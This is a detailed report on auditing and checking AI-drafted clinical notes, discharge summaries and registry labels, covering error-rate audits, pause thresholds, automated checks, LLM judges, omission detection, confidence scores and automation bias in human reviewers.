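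Hospitals may not know when a supplier has changed the model. Fox and colleagues could not obtain a version number for any of the three scribes in the census. It is therefore worth also running the fixed set on a schedule and asking for notice of updates in the contract. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (July 2026) told health service boards to secure contractual rights to monitor performance and manage changes, including updates to the AI model. Under NHS England's guidance on scribes, hospitals should also collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

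If a language model counts the errors, it needs retesting too. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) recommends tracking the model's version and validating it again periodically. Otherwise, an update to the model could be mistaken for a change in the system being tested.

A fault in one task may also affect others that use the same model. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) describes an imaginary hospital that uses AI for hospital-course summaries, consultation notes and discharge instructions. When staff find a fault in one of these, they test the other two for it and add a filter that protects all three.

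A random sample may miss a rare but disastrous error, so staff need an easy way to report one, ideally from the screen where they read the draft. The number of reports is a poor measure of the error rate, because staff report few of the problems they see. After each report, the hospital should look for the same fault in other outputs, which it can do only if it has kept the draft, the source documents, the prompt and any version number. In England, hospitals should also report concerns about an AI scribe that counts as a medical device to the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme.

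### Why a falling edit rate is ambiguous

Some suppliers report how much of each draft clinicians change, which software can measure automatically. In the Davis pilot, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words, and left 143 of the 960 notes with this data (14.9%) unedited. The average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Differences that large probably reflect personal style and specialty as well as the quality of the drafts.

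A falling edit rate may mean that the drafts have improved or that clinicians have become less careful. *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* describes a trial in which the average number of revisions fell from 1.36 to 1.26 after physicians began using AI. The researchers took this as a sign that AI had not harmed documentation. But revisions also fell slightly in the control group, from 1.27 to 1.23, and the difference between the groups' trends was not statistically significant. A count of revisions also does not show how many errors remained.

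Auditors can find out why the edit rate has fallen by checking both the drafts and the signed notes. If the drafts contain fewer serious errors than before, the tool has probably improved. If they contain as many as before but more remain in the signed notes, clinicians are catching fewer. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* recommends tracking both heavily edited and unedited notes for early signs of a change in vigilance. A rise in unedited notes is a reason to audit more of them, but it doesn't prove carelessness, because those notes may be correct.

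### When to pause the system

A team should decide before launch what would make it stop using the system. Otherwise, the system may keep making errors while staff argue about whether they are serious. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends defining warning and stop thresholds, suspending the system temporarily when safety is threatened, and planning how to return to an earlier version.

The thresholds below are examples for a system that drafts discharge summaries, with serious errors in 2% of drafts at launch.

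| Signal | Investigate | Pause |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors in a monthly audit of 100 drafts | 5 or more | 8 or more |
| Serious error in a signed summary | Every case | If the same fault could affect other patients and reviewers are likely to miss it |
| Test of a new model or prompt | Any new serious error | Keep the old version until someone has fixed the fault |
| Missing source data, such as a failed laboratory feed | Every case | At once, for the patients affected |
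| Monthly audit not done | After one missed month | After two in a row |

If the true rate is still 2%, only about one audit in 1,000 will turn up eight or more serious errors, so that result almost certainly means something has changed. Teams whose errors do more harm, such as those handling drug-safety reports, should set lower limits. The last row is included because busy departments tend to drop audits first, and after two missed months nobody knows the current error rate.

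One named person should have the authority to pause the system without waiting for a committee. The pause can cover a single ward or registry question if the fault is limited to it. Staff need to have practised working without the tool. Before restarting, the team repeats the test on the corrected version. If the fault began after the last satisfactory audit, someone should also search the summaries sent out of the hospital since then and correct the wrong ones, because family doctors may still be prescribing from them.

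## Automated checks before human review

An audit estimates how often a system makes errors, but it doesn't correct outputs outside the sample. Software can check every output before anyone uses it, then reject errors and send doubtful outputs to a person. The table lists five checks from cheapest to most expensive, with invented examples from the chart of the 68-year-old woman. Running the cheap ones first makes sense because an output that fails a simple rule doesn't need a paid call to another model.

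| Check | An error it can detect | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Format and range rules | A discharge date before the admission date | "Previous stroke: yes" instead of "no" |
| The quotation must appear in the source | An invented sentence about a follow-up appointment | Her brother's stroke, quoted as evidence that she had one |
| The quotation must support the claim | Her brother's stroke | A contradiction in a note that the system never received |
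| A second model answers the same question | A mistake that only one model makes | A mistake that both models make |
| An LLM judge compares the output with the source | "Continues on heparin" after the team stopped it | The missing penicillin reaction |

### Rules and quotations

Rules can check each field and compare fields with each other. For example, they can flag a drug with a stop date before its start date. They can also flag a potassium level of 41, which is impossible and probably means the model lost the decimal point in 4.1. But no rule will flag the error if the model writes 4.7 instead. Rules should also distinguish impossible values from rare ones, since very ill patients often have unusual results.

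More elaborate rules can check a whole summary. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that checks summaries without a language model. It splits the summary and the record into short statements, then compares their numbers, negations, order of events and logic. On 3,786 statements from 104 summaries, its precision (the share of its positive verdicts that were right) was 89% and its recall was 82%. It starts from the statements in the summary, so it would miss any fact the summary leaves out.

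When software searches the source for a quotation, it should ignore differences in capitals, spacing and quotation mark style, or it will reject genuine quotations. Even an exact match can mislead. The words "bleeding at puncture site" appear in the woman's chart, but the full entry is "No bleeding at puncture site". Requiring quotations to be whole sentences prevents this mistake, but a whole sentence can still describe someone else or be out of date.

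### Whether the quotation supports the claim

A September 2026 study of cancer symptoms shows why a genuine quotation is not enough. Hooman, Nigam and colleagues (2026), in *VERGE*, used 578 notes on adults under 50 at Parkland Health, a Dallas hospital system. They had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, check each note for six possible symptoms of colorectal cancer and a family history of the disease, and quote its evidence. A clinician had already labelled the notes, so 4,033 of the model's answers could be compared with those labels.

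The system first matched each quotation to the note. It then used a language model to judge whether the text concerned this patient, was still current and described the right symptom. When the answer was "no", it searched the note for signs that the answer should be "yes". Claims that failed these checks went to a correction step and were then checked again, for up to five rounds.

The verifier sent 367 claims for correction. Of these, 222 (60%) failed the test of clinical meaning, while at most 67 had a weak, missing or untraceable quotation. In one case, the model reported abdominal pain and quoted a sentence about bright red blood after a hard bowel movement. The sentence was in the note, but it described rectal bleeding. The verifier also found possible evidence of a symptom for 189 claims where the model had answered "no". Some claims failed more than one test.

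These counts record the verifier's own verdicts, and 226 of the 367 claims kept their original label at the end of the process. Label changes were right 98 times and wrong 35 times. Overall, precision rose from 76% to 85%, and recall stayed at 70%. An older rule-based program matched that precision without a language model, but its recall was only 61%.

The system referred only 61 claims (1.5%) to a person. By these figures, the final output missed about 210 findings and included about 90 false ones, so at least 235 wrong labels would have reached the database without review.

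### A second model's answer

Another approach is to have two models answer the same question separately and send a person only the answers that differ. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Clinical Abstraction in Pulmonary Embolism Registries* (Alwakeel, Buck and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 500 scan reports from two US sources. The models labelled pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), its location and related findings such as strain on the heart. The study paired two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 with Phi-4, a smaller model.

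Llama and Phi-4 disagreed on only 3–4% of labels, but each report had many labels, so 17–26% of reports contained at least one disagreement. When both models labelled a clot as present, they were right at least 95% of the time, and when both labelled it as absent, at least 98%. For the other findings, the figures were at least 90% and 95% respectively. Up to one in ten of the agreed positive labels for one of these findings could therefore be wrong, and nobody would review them.

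In one of the two collections, more than half of the disagreements arose because software could not read a model's output. A format check and a retry might resolve many of these without a clinician. The disagreement rate also depends on the second model. With Gemma 3 instead of Phi-4, about 40% of reports contained a disagreement. The large models save staff time but are slower than human reviewers, taking around two minutes per report compared with about a minute and a half.

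This method only works if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one general benchmark and 42% on another. The overlap was greater between models from the same developer, and between more accurate models. *A Semi-Automated Annotation Workflow for Paediatric Histopathology Reports Using Small Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in medical text, where two small models gave identical wrong answers 504 times, or in 14% of cases.

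In *Clinical Intent Extraction* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026), three models from different companies extracted planned actions, such as a repeat blood test, from clinical text. They agreed on an action's timing about 90% of the time, but only 45% of the timings were right in a human check. All three tended to supply a time where the text gave none, so a majority vote would have accepted those invented times.

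Agreement among the three models on the main details was more useful. A human reviewer kept the models' labels in 88.4% of cases where all three agreed and in 60.4% of cases where they did not. The reviewer, a computer science student, saw the proposed label before deciding, which may have raised both figures.

Two models can also be missing the same source information, as *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) points out. Both will repeat an error if neither receives the note that corrects it. A team can reduce shared errors by choosing models from different developers, but people still need to check a random sample of the answers the models agree on.

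### LLM judges and disputed claims

An LLM judge can review a whole summary because it doesn't need a quotation or a fixed list of answers, but its flags can be wrong. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026), GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about European heart guidelines. GPT-4.1-mini then split each answer into separate claims and compared them with passages from the guidelines. It flagged 606 claims, but a manual audit confirmed only 284 (47%) as errors. Another 235 flags were the judge's mistakes, and the rest were for claims that followed another source or an older edition of the guideline.

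The system automatically rewrote the claims that the judge flagged. This removed most errors but introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors left in the final answers. In patient records, having a judge flag a sentence is safer than letting the system change it without anyone seeing the change. A single run caught only 36–41% of the confirmed errors, while three runs together caught 71–80%.

GPT-5.4 then acted as a second judge. It repeated 113 of the first judge's 235 mistaken flags. It also disputed 11 of 300 claims that the first judge had accepted. A physician who did not know the verdicts checked all 11 and a random 89 of the other 289. Three of the 11 disputed claims were wrong (27.3%), compared with two of the 89 (2.2%).

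Disputed claims are a good place to start a review, although with only 11 of them, the true error rate could be from about 10% to 57%. Most errors were probably among the 289 undisputed claims. At an error rate of 2.2%, those would contain six or seven errors, so a reviewer who read only the disputed claims would find about a third of the total. The proportions may differ for patient records, which this study did not test.

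An automated judge can find about as many errors as human reviewers without finding the same ones. In *CliniCIRCA* (2026), which turned discharge summaries into timelines, human reviewers counted 608 timing errors and the judge counted 602. But the judge missed 169 of the 175 cases in which reviewers found that a model had given a pre-admission drug or personal detail too specific a time. The totals were close because the judge counted more errors of other kinds. A team validating a judge should therefore compare the errors it finds with those found by human reviewers, one by one.

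### Why judges miss omissions

Fox and colleagues tested judges on 500 pairs of notes in August 2026. Each pair had a complete note and a copy with one planted error. The researchers removed a fact from 298 of the copies and added or altered one in the other 202. They measured how often a judge gave the flawed copy a lower score than the complete note. A judge that guessed would do so half the time (0.5), and a perfect judge would do so every time (1).

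The eight designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions, even though four of them had explicit instructions to look for missing information. Asking for a numerical score instead of a yes or no, or combining eight answers, helped only slightly.

The task is harder in practice because there is no complete version of the same note for comparison. The best design flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two other designs flagged about 41% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete ones.

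The likely reason is that an omission leaves nothing in the note to check. The judge can check "allergic to aspirin" against the transcript, but leaving out a penicillin allergy doesn't make any sentence in the note false. To find the omission, the judge, like a human reader, would have to start from the transcript, and asking it "Is anything missing?" doesn't make it do so. Fox and colleagues cite *AbsenceBench*, a test outside medicine in which models found gaps more easily when researchers marked where they had deleted text. A hospital can't add such markers because it would first need to know where the gaps were.

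The scribe census also relied on models to find errors, so it probably undercounted omissions.

### Checking a list of facts

The remedy is to turn one vague question into many specific ones. Fox and colleagues built a system that first lists the important facts in the transcript, typically about 39, without access to the note. It then removes duplicates and unsupported items, and grades how serious it would be to omit each remaining fact. Finally, it checks whether each fact is in the note and flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

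They also tested a single prompt that tells the model to make the list and check each fact itself, and they let the model reason at length before answering.

| | Separate steps | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Complete notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
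| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |

The single prompt finds more omissions for about a tenth of the price, but the reviewer then has to search the whole transcript. With the separate steps, the reviewer knows what to look for, such as a missing allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic. The system needs to act on each missing fact. If it averages the results instead, complete notes score 95% and notes with an omission score 93%, because one fact in 39 barely changes the average.

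With either method, an unflagged note may still lack an important fact. Suppose 200 of 1,000 notes do. The separate steps would flag 49 of those 200 notes and about 22 complete ones. Of the 929 unflagged notes, 151 would still have an omission, so the risk of an omission falls only from 20% to 16%. The single prompt would reduce it to about 14%.

Both methods do badly when a fact is missing from its proper place but appears elsewhere in the note. The separate steps flagged none of 57 such notes, and the single prompt flagged four. A misplaced fact may be harmless if the next doctor reads the whole note, but not if they look only under "Allergies". Checking a note against a list of facts from the transcript also won't detect what a scribe has invented, so the system with separate steps needs another check for false statements.

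The false-alarm rates rose sharply on 261 real notes from commercial scribes. With the same thresholds, the separate steps flagged 22% of the notes in which the census had found no error, and the single prompt flagged 44%. Some of those notes may have had omissions that the census missed, so the true false-alarm rates could be lower. After the researchers reset its threshold, the single prompt found 32% of the notes with a known omission and flagged 5% of the others. A hospital should therefore use its own notes to set the threshold.

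### Confidence scores

The simplest way to choose outputs for review may be to use the model's confidence, which can mean several things. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes confidence expressed in words in the model's output from the probability the model assigns to each token as it generates text, and one can be reliable when the other is not.

A model's stated confidence is often useless for checking its answers. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, older models such as GPT-4 stated more than 80% confidence in their exam answers, right or wrong. Their token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones better. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* found almost no correlation between stated confidence and accuracy on radiology reports (0.124 at most,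 where 1 would be perfect). Grok's stated confidence was ten out of ten for 69% of its answers.

A model's stated confidence can match its accuracy more closely when the question is narrower. When Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled findings as present or absent, the two differed by only 1.4 percentage points on average, according to *Unknown is not normal* (2026). But a model that reports 98% confidence in every answer and is right 98% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence scores don't help a reviewer find the 2% of answers that are wrong.

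Hooman and colleagues tried using token probabilities to find symptoms the model had missed. They flagged 571 uncertain "no" answers, of which only 53 were wrong. A further automated review corrected five of these errors but turned 35 correct answers into false positives. The uncertain answers mostly reflected ambiguous notes, which a person might also find hard to label.

Teams can also run a model several times and treat differences between its answers as a sign of uncertainty. In *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models*, a small study of gum disease, all four grading errors occurred where three runs had split two to one. Agreement between runs is a less reliable sign that an answer is correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 runs per question on difficult science questions. Where at least 80% of GPT-4.1's runs agreed, the majority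 answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

Learning from clinicians' corrections is a more promising approach. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini to decide when 136 patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, had moved to a new stage of treatment. Most errors came from a few kinds of decision. For example, changes involving a stem-cell transplant made up 9% of decisions but 34% of errors.

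The system groups similar decisions and estimates the chance that a new one is wrong as (e + 4p) ÷ (n + 4), where n is the number of similar decisions that clinicians have reviewed, e is the number they reversed, and p is a starting estimate based on how consistently clinicians decide such cases. If clinicians have reversed three of ten decisions and p is 20%, the estimate is 3.8 ÷ 14, or 27%. The starting estimate has less influence as clinicians review more decisions.

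In simulations, the researchers measured what share of patients clinicians had to review before no more than 5% of the whole group had an uncorrected error. Clinicians had to review 82% of patients when they were selected at random, 62% when they were selected by the model's stated confidence, and 45% when they were selected by the researchers' method. With perfect knowledge of the errors, they would have had to review 30%. The simulations used decisions that clinicians had already made, so the reduction is unproven in live work.

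### Declining to answer

The cardiac registry study found that models seldom decline to answer when they should, but ordinary software can enforce a refusal when information is missing. In *Unknown is not normal*, a model extracts the facts from a note and a separate program calculates the patient's risk score. If a missing fact could change the result, the program leaves the score undetermined.

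Missing values matter most for scores that need several test results, such as the HEART score, which estimates the risk to patients with chest pain. In one set of 125 case reports, the text contained enough information to determine the score in only 13%. Treating every missing value as normal gave the right risk category in just 22%. Reporting the score as undetermined can prompt someone to look up the missing blood test, which they would have no reason to do if the score were falsely low.

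## What human reviewers catch and miss

Automated checks pass doubtful outputs to a person, who then has to find the errors. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how well people do this with AI summaries. Three clinicians each compared 25 summaries of consultations or hospital stays with the source text. In 38 of the 75 reviews, they had no warnings from software, and in those they found 50.4% of the omissions and removed or rewrote 47% of the unsupported sentences. A review took 11.4 minutes on average.

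The clinicians were among the paper's authors and knew they were looking for errors, so busy doctors may find fewer errors. One clinician found 70% of the omissions and another only 20%. Part of that gap is probably disagreement about what matters. The list of omissions that counted came from GPT-5, and only about 15% of the sentences that the clinicians marked as missing were on it. Physicians also disagree with each other. In Lin and colleagues' study, 5.6 omissions per summary mattered to at least one physician, but only 2.8 mattered to both.

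Longer records would take far more time to review. The clinicians needed about 8.4 seconds per sentence of source text. Bedi and colleagues also tested their software on a private collection of hospital records that averaged 359 sentences. At that pace, a clinician would need about 50 minutes per record.

In the other 37 reviews, software highlighted summary sentences that looked unsupported and source sentences that looked important but missing from the summary. The clinician or the software identified 79.0% of the omissions, in the same amount of time. But the finished summaries seem to have been no better. When GPT-5 checked the edited versions, omissions had fallen by about 12 percentage points with or without the warnings. Clinicians corrected highlighted unsupported sentences no more often than those the software had missed. A team that adds warnings should therefore count the errors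 left in the signed text.

### Planted errors and extracted data

Researchers can measure detection more exactly by planting the errors themselves. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (2026), 12 radiologists proofread 100 Chinese reports that contained 64 planted errors, such as "right" for "left". Residents, who are still in training, found about half of the errors, and more experienced radiologists found 69–94%. Residents found only 25–50% of the critical omissions. In a typical omission, a finding appeared in the body of the report but not in its conclusion. These omissions were easier to spot than most omissions in a summary because the reader did not have to open another document.

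Specialists did well in a similar exercise, *RadMatch* (2026). Four radiologists logged an average of 1.3 errors in reports with one or two planted errors, 2.7 in reports with three or four, and 4.2 in reports with five to seven. They raised few false alarms, logging three errors in 32 readings of reports with no planted errors. They judged 71% of the invented findings clinically insignificant, although the researchers had intended every planted error to matter.

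People who verify extracted data seem better at removing wrong values than at noticing missing ones. In *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, a preprint by Gartlehner and colleagues, a person checked everything the model had extracted from published trials. After this check, 98.9% of the values were correct, but the data included only 89.4% of the values that they should have. Missing items were also the most common error when people worked without a model, so the AI draft may not have caused the omissions.

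### Why a good draft is hard to check

If 2% of discharge summaries contain a serious error, a doctor who checks ten a day will come across one about every five working days. AHRQ warns that people monitor reliable systems less closely, and may become less vigilant over time if errors are rare. Better models could therefore make the remaining errors harder to catch. Half of the reports in the emergency radiology test contained errors, so its detection rates may overestimate the share of errors that reviewers catch in daily work.

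Wrong sentences in a model's draft tend to read as smoothly as correct ones. Bala (2026), in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, gives examples from the scribe pilot at the University of California, Davis. One draft recorded diabetes in a patient who did not have it, and another told a patient to start taking aspirin that nobody had prescribed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent text increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly. A study of ten readers, reported in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, offers some support. Well-argued explanations from a language model helped readers accept correct advice, but may have led them to rely on wrong advice.

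*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. A doctor can check a potassium level in a summary against the laboratory table in seconds, but has to read the notes from the whole stay to confirm "no complications".

A draft can also change where the reviewer looks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 study in which ten readers examined 60 mammogram cases, first alone and six weeks later with commercial AI software. In the 14 cases where the software missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often and for slightly less time. False alarms did less harm. Readers were more likely to call a healthy breast healthy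 when the software had wrongly marked it (39%) than when they worked alone (21%).

As with the unmarked cancer, nothing on the page draws attention to an omission in a summary. A summary neatly divided by medical problem may even make the doctor less inclined to look for a problem that was left out.

Reviewers of scribe notes can also rely on their memory of the visit. But AHRQ points out that people remember information better when they produce it themselves, so a clinician who no longer writes notes may remember less of the visit.

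### How fast people read

Most measured reading times come from radiology. Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, timed three readers who wrote reports from a standard template or from simulated AI drafts. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* reviews two studies of chest X-rays. *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*, in Radiology Business, covers five radiologists who read 756 X-rays with AI drafts. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports times from routine screening in Germany.

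| Source | Comparison | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| Acosta and colleagues | Chest CT from a template, or from an AI draft | 573 or 435 |
| *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, first study | Chest X-ray without or with an AI draft report | 34.2 or 19.8 |
| The same review, second study | Chest X-ray without or with AI, where AI found nothing | 13.1 or 10.8 |
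| The same review, second study | Chest X-ray without or with AI, where there were findings | 18.4 or 18.6 |
| Radiology Business | AI drafts at the start or end of the study | 25.8 or 19.3 |
| *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* | Mammograms that AI left unclassified or labelled normal | 30 or 16 |

Faster reading is not necessarily worse. The mammograms that AI labelled normal were probably easier to read. In the first chest X-ray study, radiologists with drafts detected several kinds of abnormality more often, though one author worked for the developer. Acosta and colleagues put one to three errors in half of their drafts, and the finished reports still had slightly fewer serious errors than reports written from a template (0.27 against 0.38 per report). With only 59 reports, that difference could easily be due to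 chance.

It is more worrying when reviewers become faster and less critical while the tool stays the same. Radiology Business reports that the share of drafts radiologists accepted without changes rose from 54.6% to 60.2% during the study. The researchers attributed this to growing confidence and did not find that the final reports became less accurate. However, radiologists look at the scan whenever they write a report, while a doctor can approve a discharge summary without opening the notes.

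### Two trials with deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The recommendations were error-free for half of the physicians, while for the other half the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations.

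Physicians given error-free advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. If the whole difference in reasoning scores came from the three cases with flawed advice, that advice lowered scores in those cases by about 28 points.

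The trial had no group without AI, so some of the difference may reflect the loss of good advice rather than the influence of bad advice. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study in which wrong advice made 223 health professionals significantly less accurate than their own baseline.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

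Qazi, Ali and colleagues, who ran the Pakistani trial, tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. That half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

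According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's entry for the trial, the researchers planned to have Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and software would average the ratings to set the traffic light. The light would be red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on the medical tests, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if the usual accuracy was 90%, an average rating of 85% would give red and 95% would give orange.

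The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The traffic light may also work less well on real errors. The researchers planted the errors in this trial, so the three models had a fair chance of recognising them. When a model makes its own mistake, other models often make the same one, and all three might give the wrong answer high confidence.

### What carries over to summaries and labels

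Both trials tested diagnosis, and no participants were asked to check a summary or a label against a chart, so the 14-point loss and the 7.6-point gain are not estimates for that work.

A summary is in one respect easier to review than a diagnosis in a written case, because the chart often shows whether the summary is right, whereas nothing in the case proves a diagnosis wrong. For the 68-year-old woman, the note from day four shows that "continues on heparin" is wrong. This advantage is greatest when a label comes with its supporting sentence. But the physicians in the trials had the whole case in front of them, and a reviewer of a hospital stay may have to search hundreds of notes. In daily work, errors also occur in far fewer than half of outputs, which probably makes them harder to notice.

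The first trial suggests that a hospital shouldn't rely on training alone, since those physicians had just learned to question AI output and were free to ignore it. The second suggests that a warning about a particular output can help. Applying a traffic light to a summary is harder. With one light for the whole page, the doctor can't tell which of 40 statements to doubt, and a light beside each statement can't mark something the summary leaves out.

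Over-reliance may also be weaker in real care than in experiments. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, researchers looked for signs that specialists had copied a chatbot's assessments into their own notes. They could not reliably tell which notes came from doctors who had the chatbot's help. This offers some reassurance that the doctors kept thinking for themselves, but it does not show whether they noticed the chatbot's mistakes.

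### The case against human review

Some critics argue that human review can make good AI output worse. In August 2026 *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), the essay cites a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people and AI improved results when people were better at the task, but produced worse results than AI alone when AI was better. The essay also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone.

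In an earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) similarly found that access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, although the model alone scored higher than the physicians did.

Emanuel and colleagues offer two explanations. People, especially experts, often override advice even after learning it is more accurate than their own judgement. They may also lose skill at tasks they hand over to AI. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence in their essay comes from simulated cases. One co-author invests in OpenAI, and another runs an AI health company.

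The argument applies to summaries and labels too, because a reviewer can make a correct output wrong. Suppose a share *e* of outputs is wrong, and reviewers correct a share *d* of those but introduce an equally serious error into a share *c* of the correct ones. Review lowers the error rate only if e × d is greater than (1 − e) × c. If 2% of outputs are wrong and reviewers correct half of them, review helps only if they introduce errors into less than about 1% of the correct ones. If a better model gets only 0.2% wrong and reviewers still correct half of those, the limit is about 0.1%.

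Reviewers with too little expertise could make a model's labels less accurate. *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026) compared the open model Llama 3.3 70B with non-expert staff who had labelled the same stroke charts. Where the two disagreed, experts sided with the model every time on whether the patient had received a clot-dissolving drug, and 95% of the time on the severity score. If those staff had reviewed the model's answers and replaced them with their own, they would have made both fields worse.

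People can sometimes safely skip part of the review. The German screening researchers modelled what would have happened if radiologists had not read the 56.7% of mammograms that AI labelled normal. The cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, and fewer women would have had to return for further tests. That software does one narrow task and has been tested on a very large scale, which is not true of most tools that summarise charts.

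Medical organisations reject the essay's conclusion. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios that for now "physicians have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji urges caution because of medicine's long experience with quality improvement. Neither addresses how many errors reviewers catch.

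A stronger reply is that the result depends on how an organisation arranges the review. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study all received the same flawed advice, and those given the cues did better. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), research coordinators extracted details from clinical trial plans faster and more accurately with AI than without it. A reviewer with access to the full record can also supply a laboratory result that the model was not given.

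The choice of reviewer matters as well. In the stroke study, senior physicians labelled every field with at least 95% accuracy, while a junior medical student was 50% accurate on intracranial angioplasty, a procedure to widen an artery inside the skull. The model was also weak on that field, and when it disagreed with the non-expert staff there, the staff were right 95% of the time. If a hospital had stopped human checks because the model was better on most fields, it would have had no one to correct the model's angioplasty errors.

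## Designing the human review step

A team designing human review of a model's outputs has to decide who the reviewers are, what they see first, how much they read and what they do with a wrong answer, because each choice affects how many errors get through.

### Who reviews, and with what authority

The reviewer should be able to do the task without the model. A reviewer's competence can vary between questions on the same form. For example, an experienced registry abstractor may be better than a cardiologist at working out which of three arrival times counts, while the cardiologist is better at judging why a patient needed the procedure.

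When only one person can answer a question about a patient, any hospital can send it to that person instead of whoever is on the rota. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* describes a system for early-stage cancer trials that classes patients as eligible, ineligible or ambiguous. For each ambiguous patient, it emails the trial's lead investigator a list of the facts it needs and uses the reply to classify the patient again. The developers tested it only on invented cases.

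Reviewers need permission to change a value, reject a whole output, or hold one back past a deadline without asking a manager whose targets will suffer. They also need the full record, because someone who sees only the documents the model received can't tell what is missing from them.

### Whether reviewers answer first

A reviewer can either correct the model's answer or give their own before seeing it and then compare the two. Correcting lets the model's answer influence the reviewer, and may not save time. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 online workers tag excerpts from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Some groups saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. The suggestions made most of these groups more confident but no faster, and moved their labels strongly towards the model's.

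When the researchers scored the models against those labels, the models appeared more accurate than before. The influence may be weaker for a fact such as a date of surgery, because themes are partly a matter of opinion. Even so, a hospital shouldn't estimate a model's error rate from labels that people produced by correcting that model's output.

Some labelling projects hide the model's answer until the person has given one. Duolingo, the language-learning company, labels short sentences by what they reveal about the speaker, such as age or diet. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) explains that Duolingo's annotators judge each sentence before they see the model's output. A senior expert then audits random items and reviews selected disagreements.

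The comparison also revealed mistakes by the original annotators. They were usually right when they marked an attribute, but for most attributes they missed many of the sentences that had it, often about half. The researchers chose many sentences on which the model and the annotators disagreed, so the annotators probably missed a smaller share in ordinary work.

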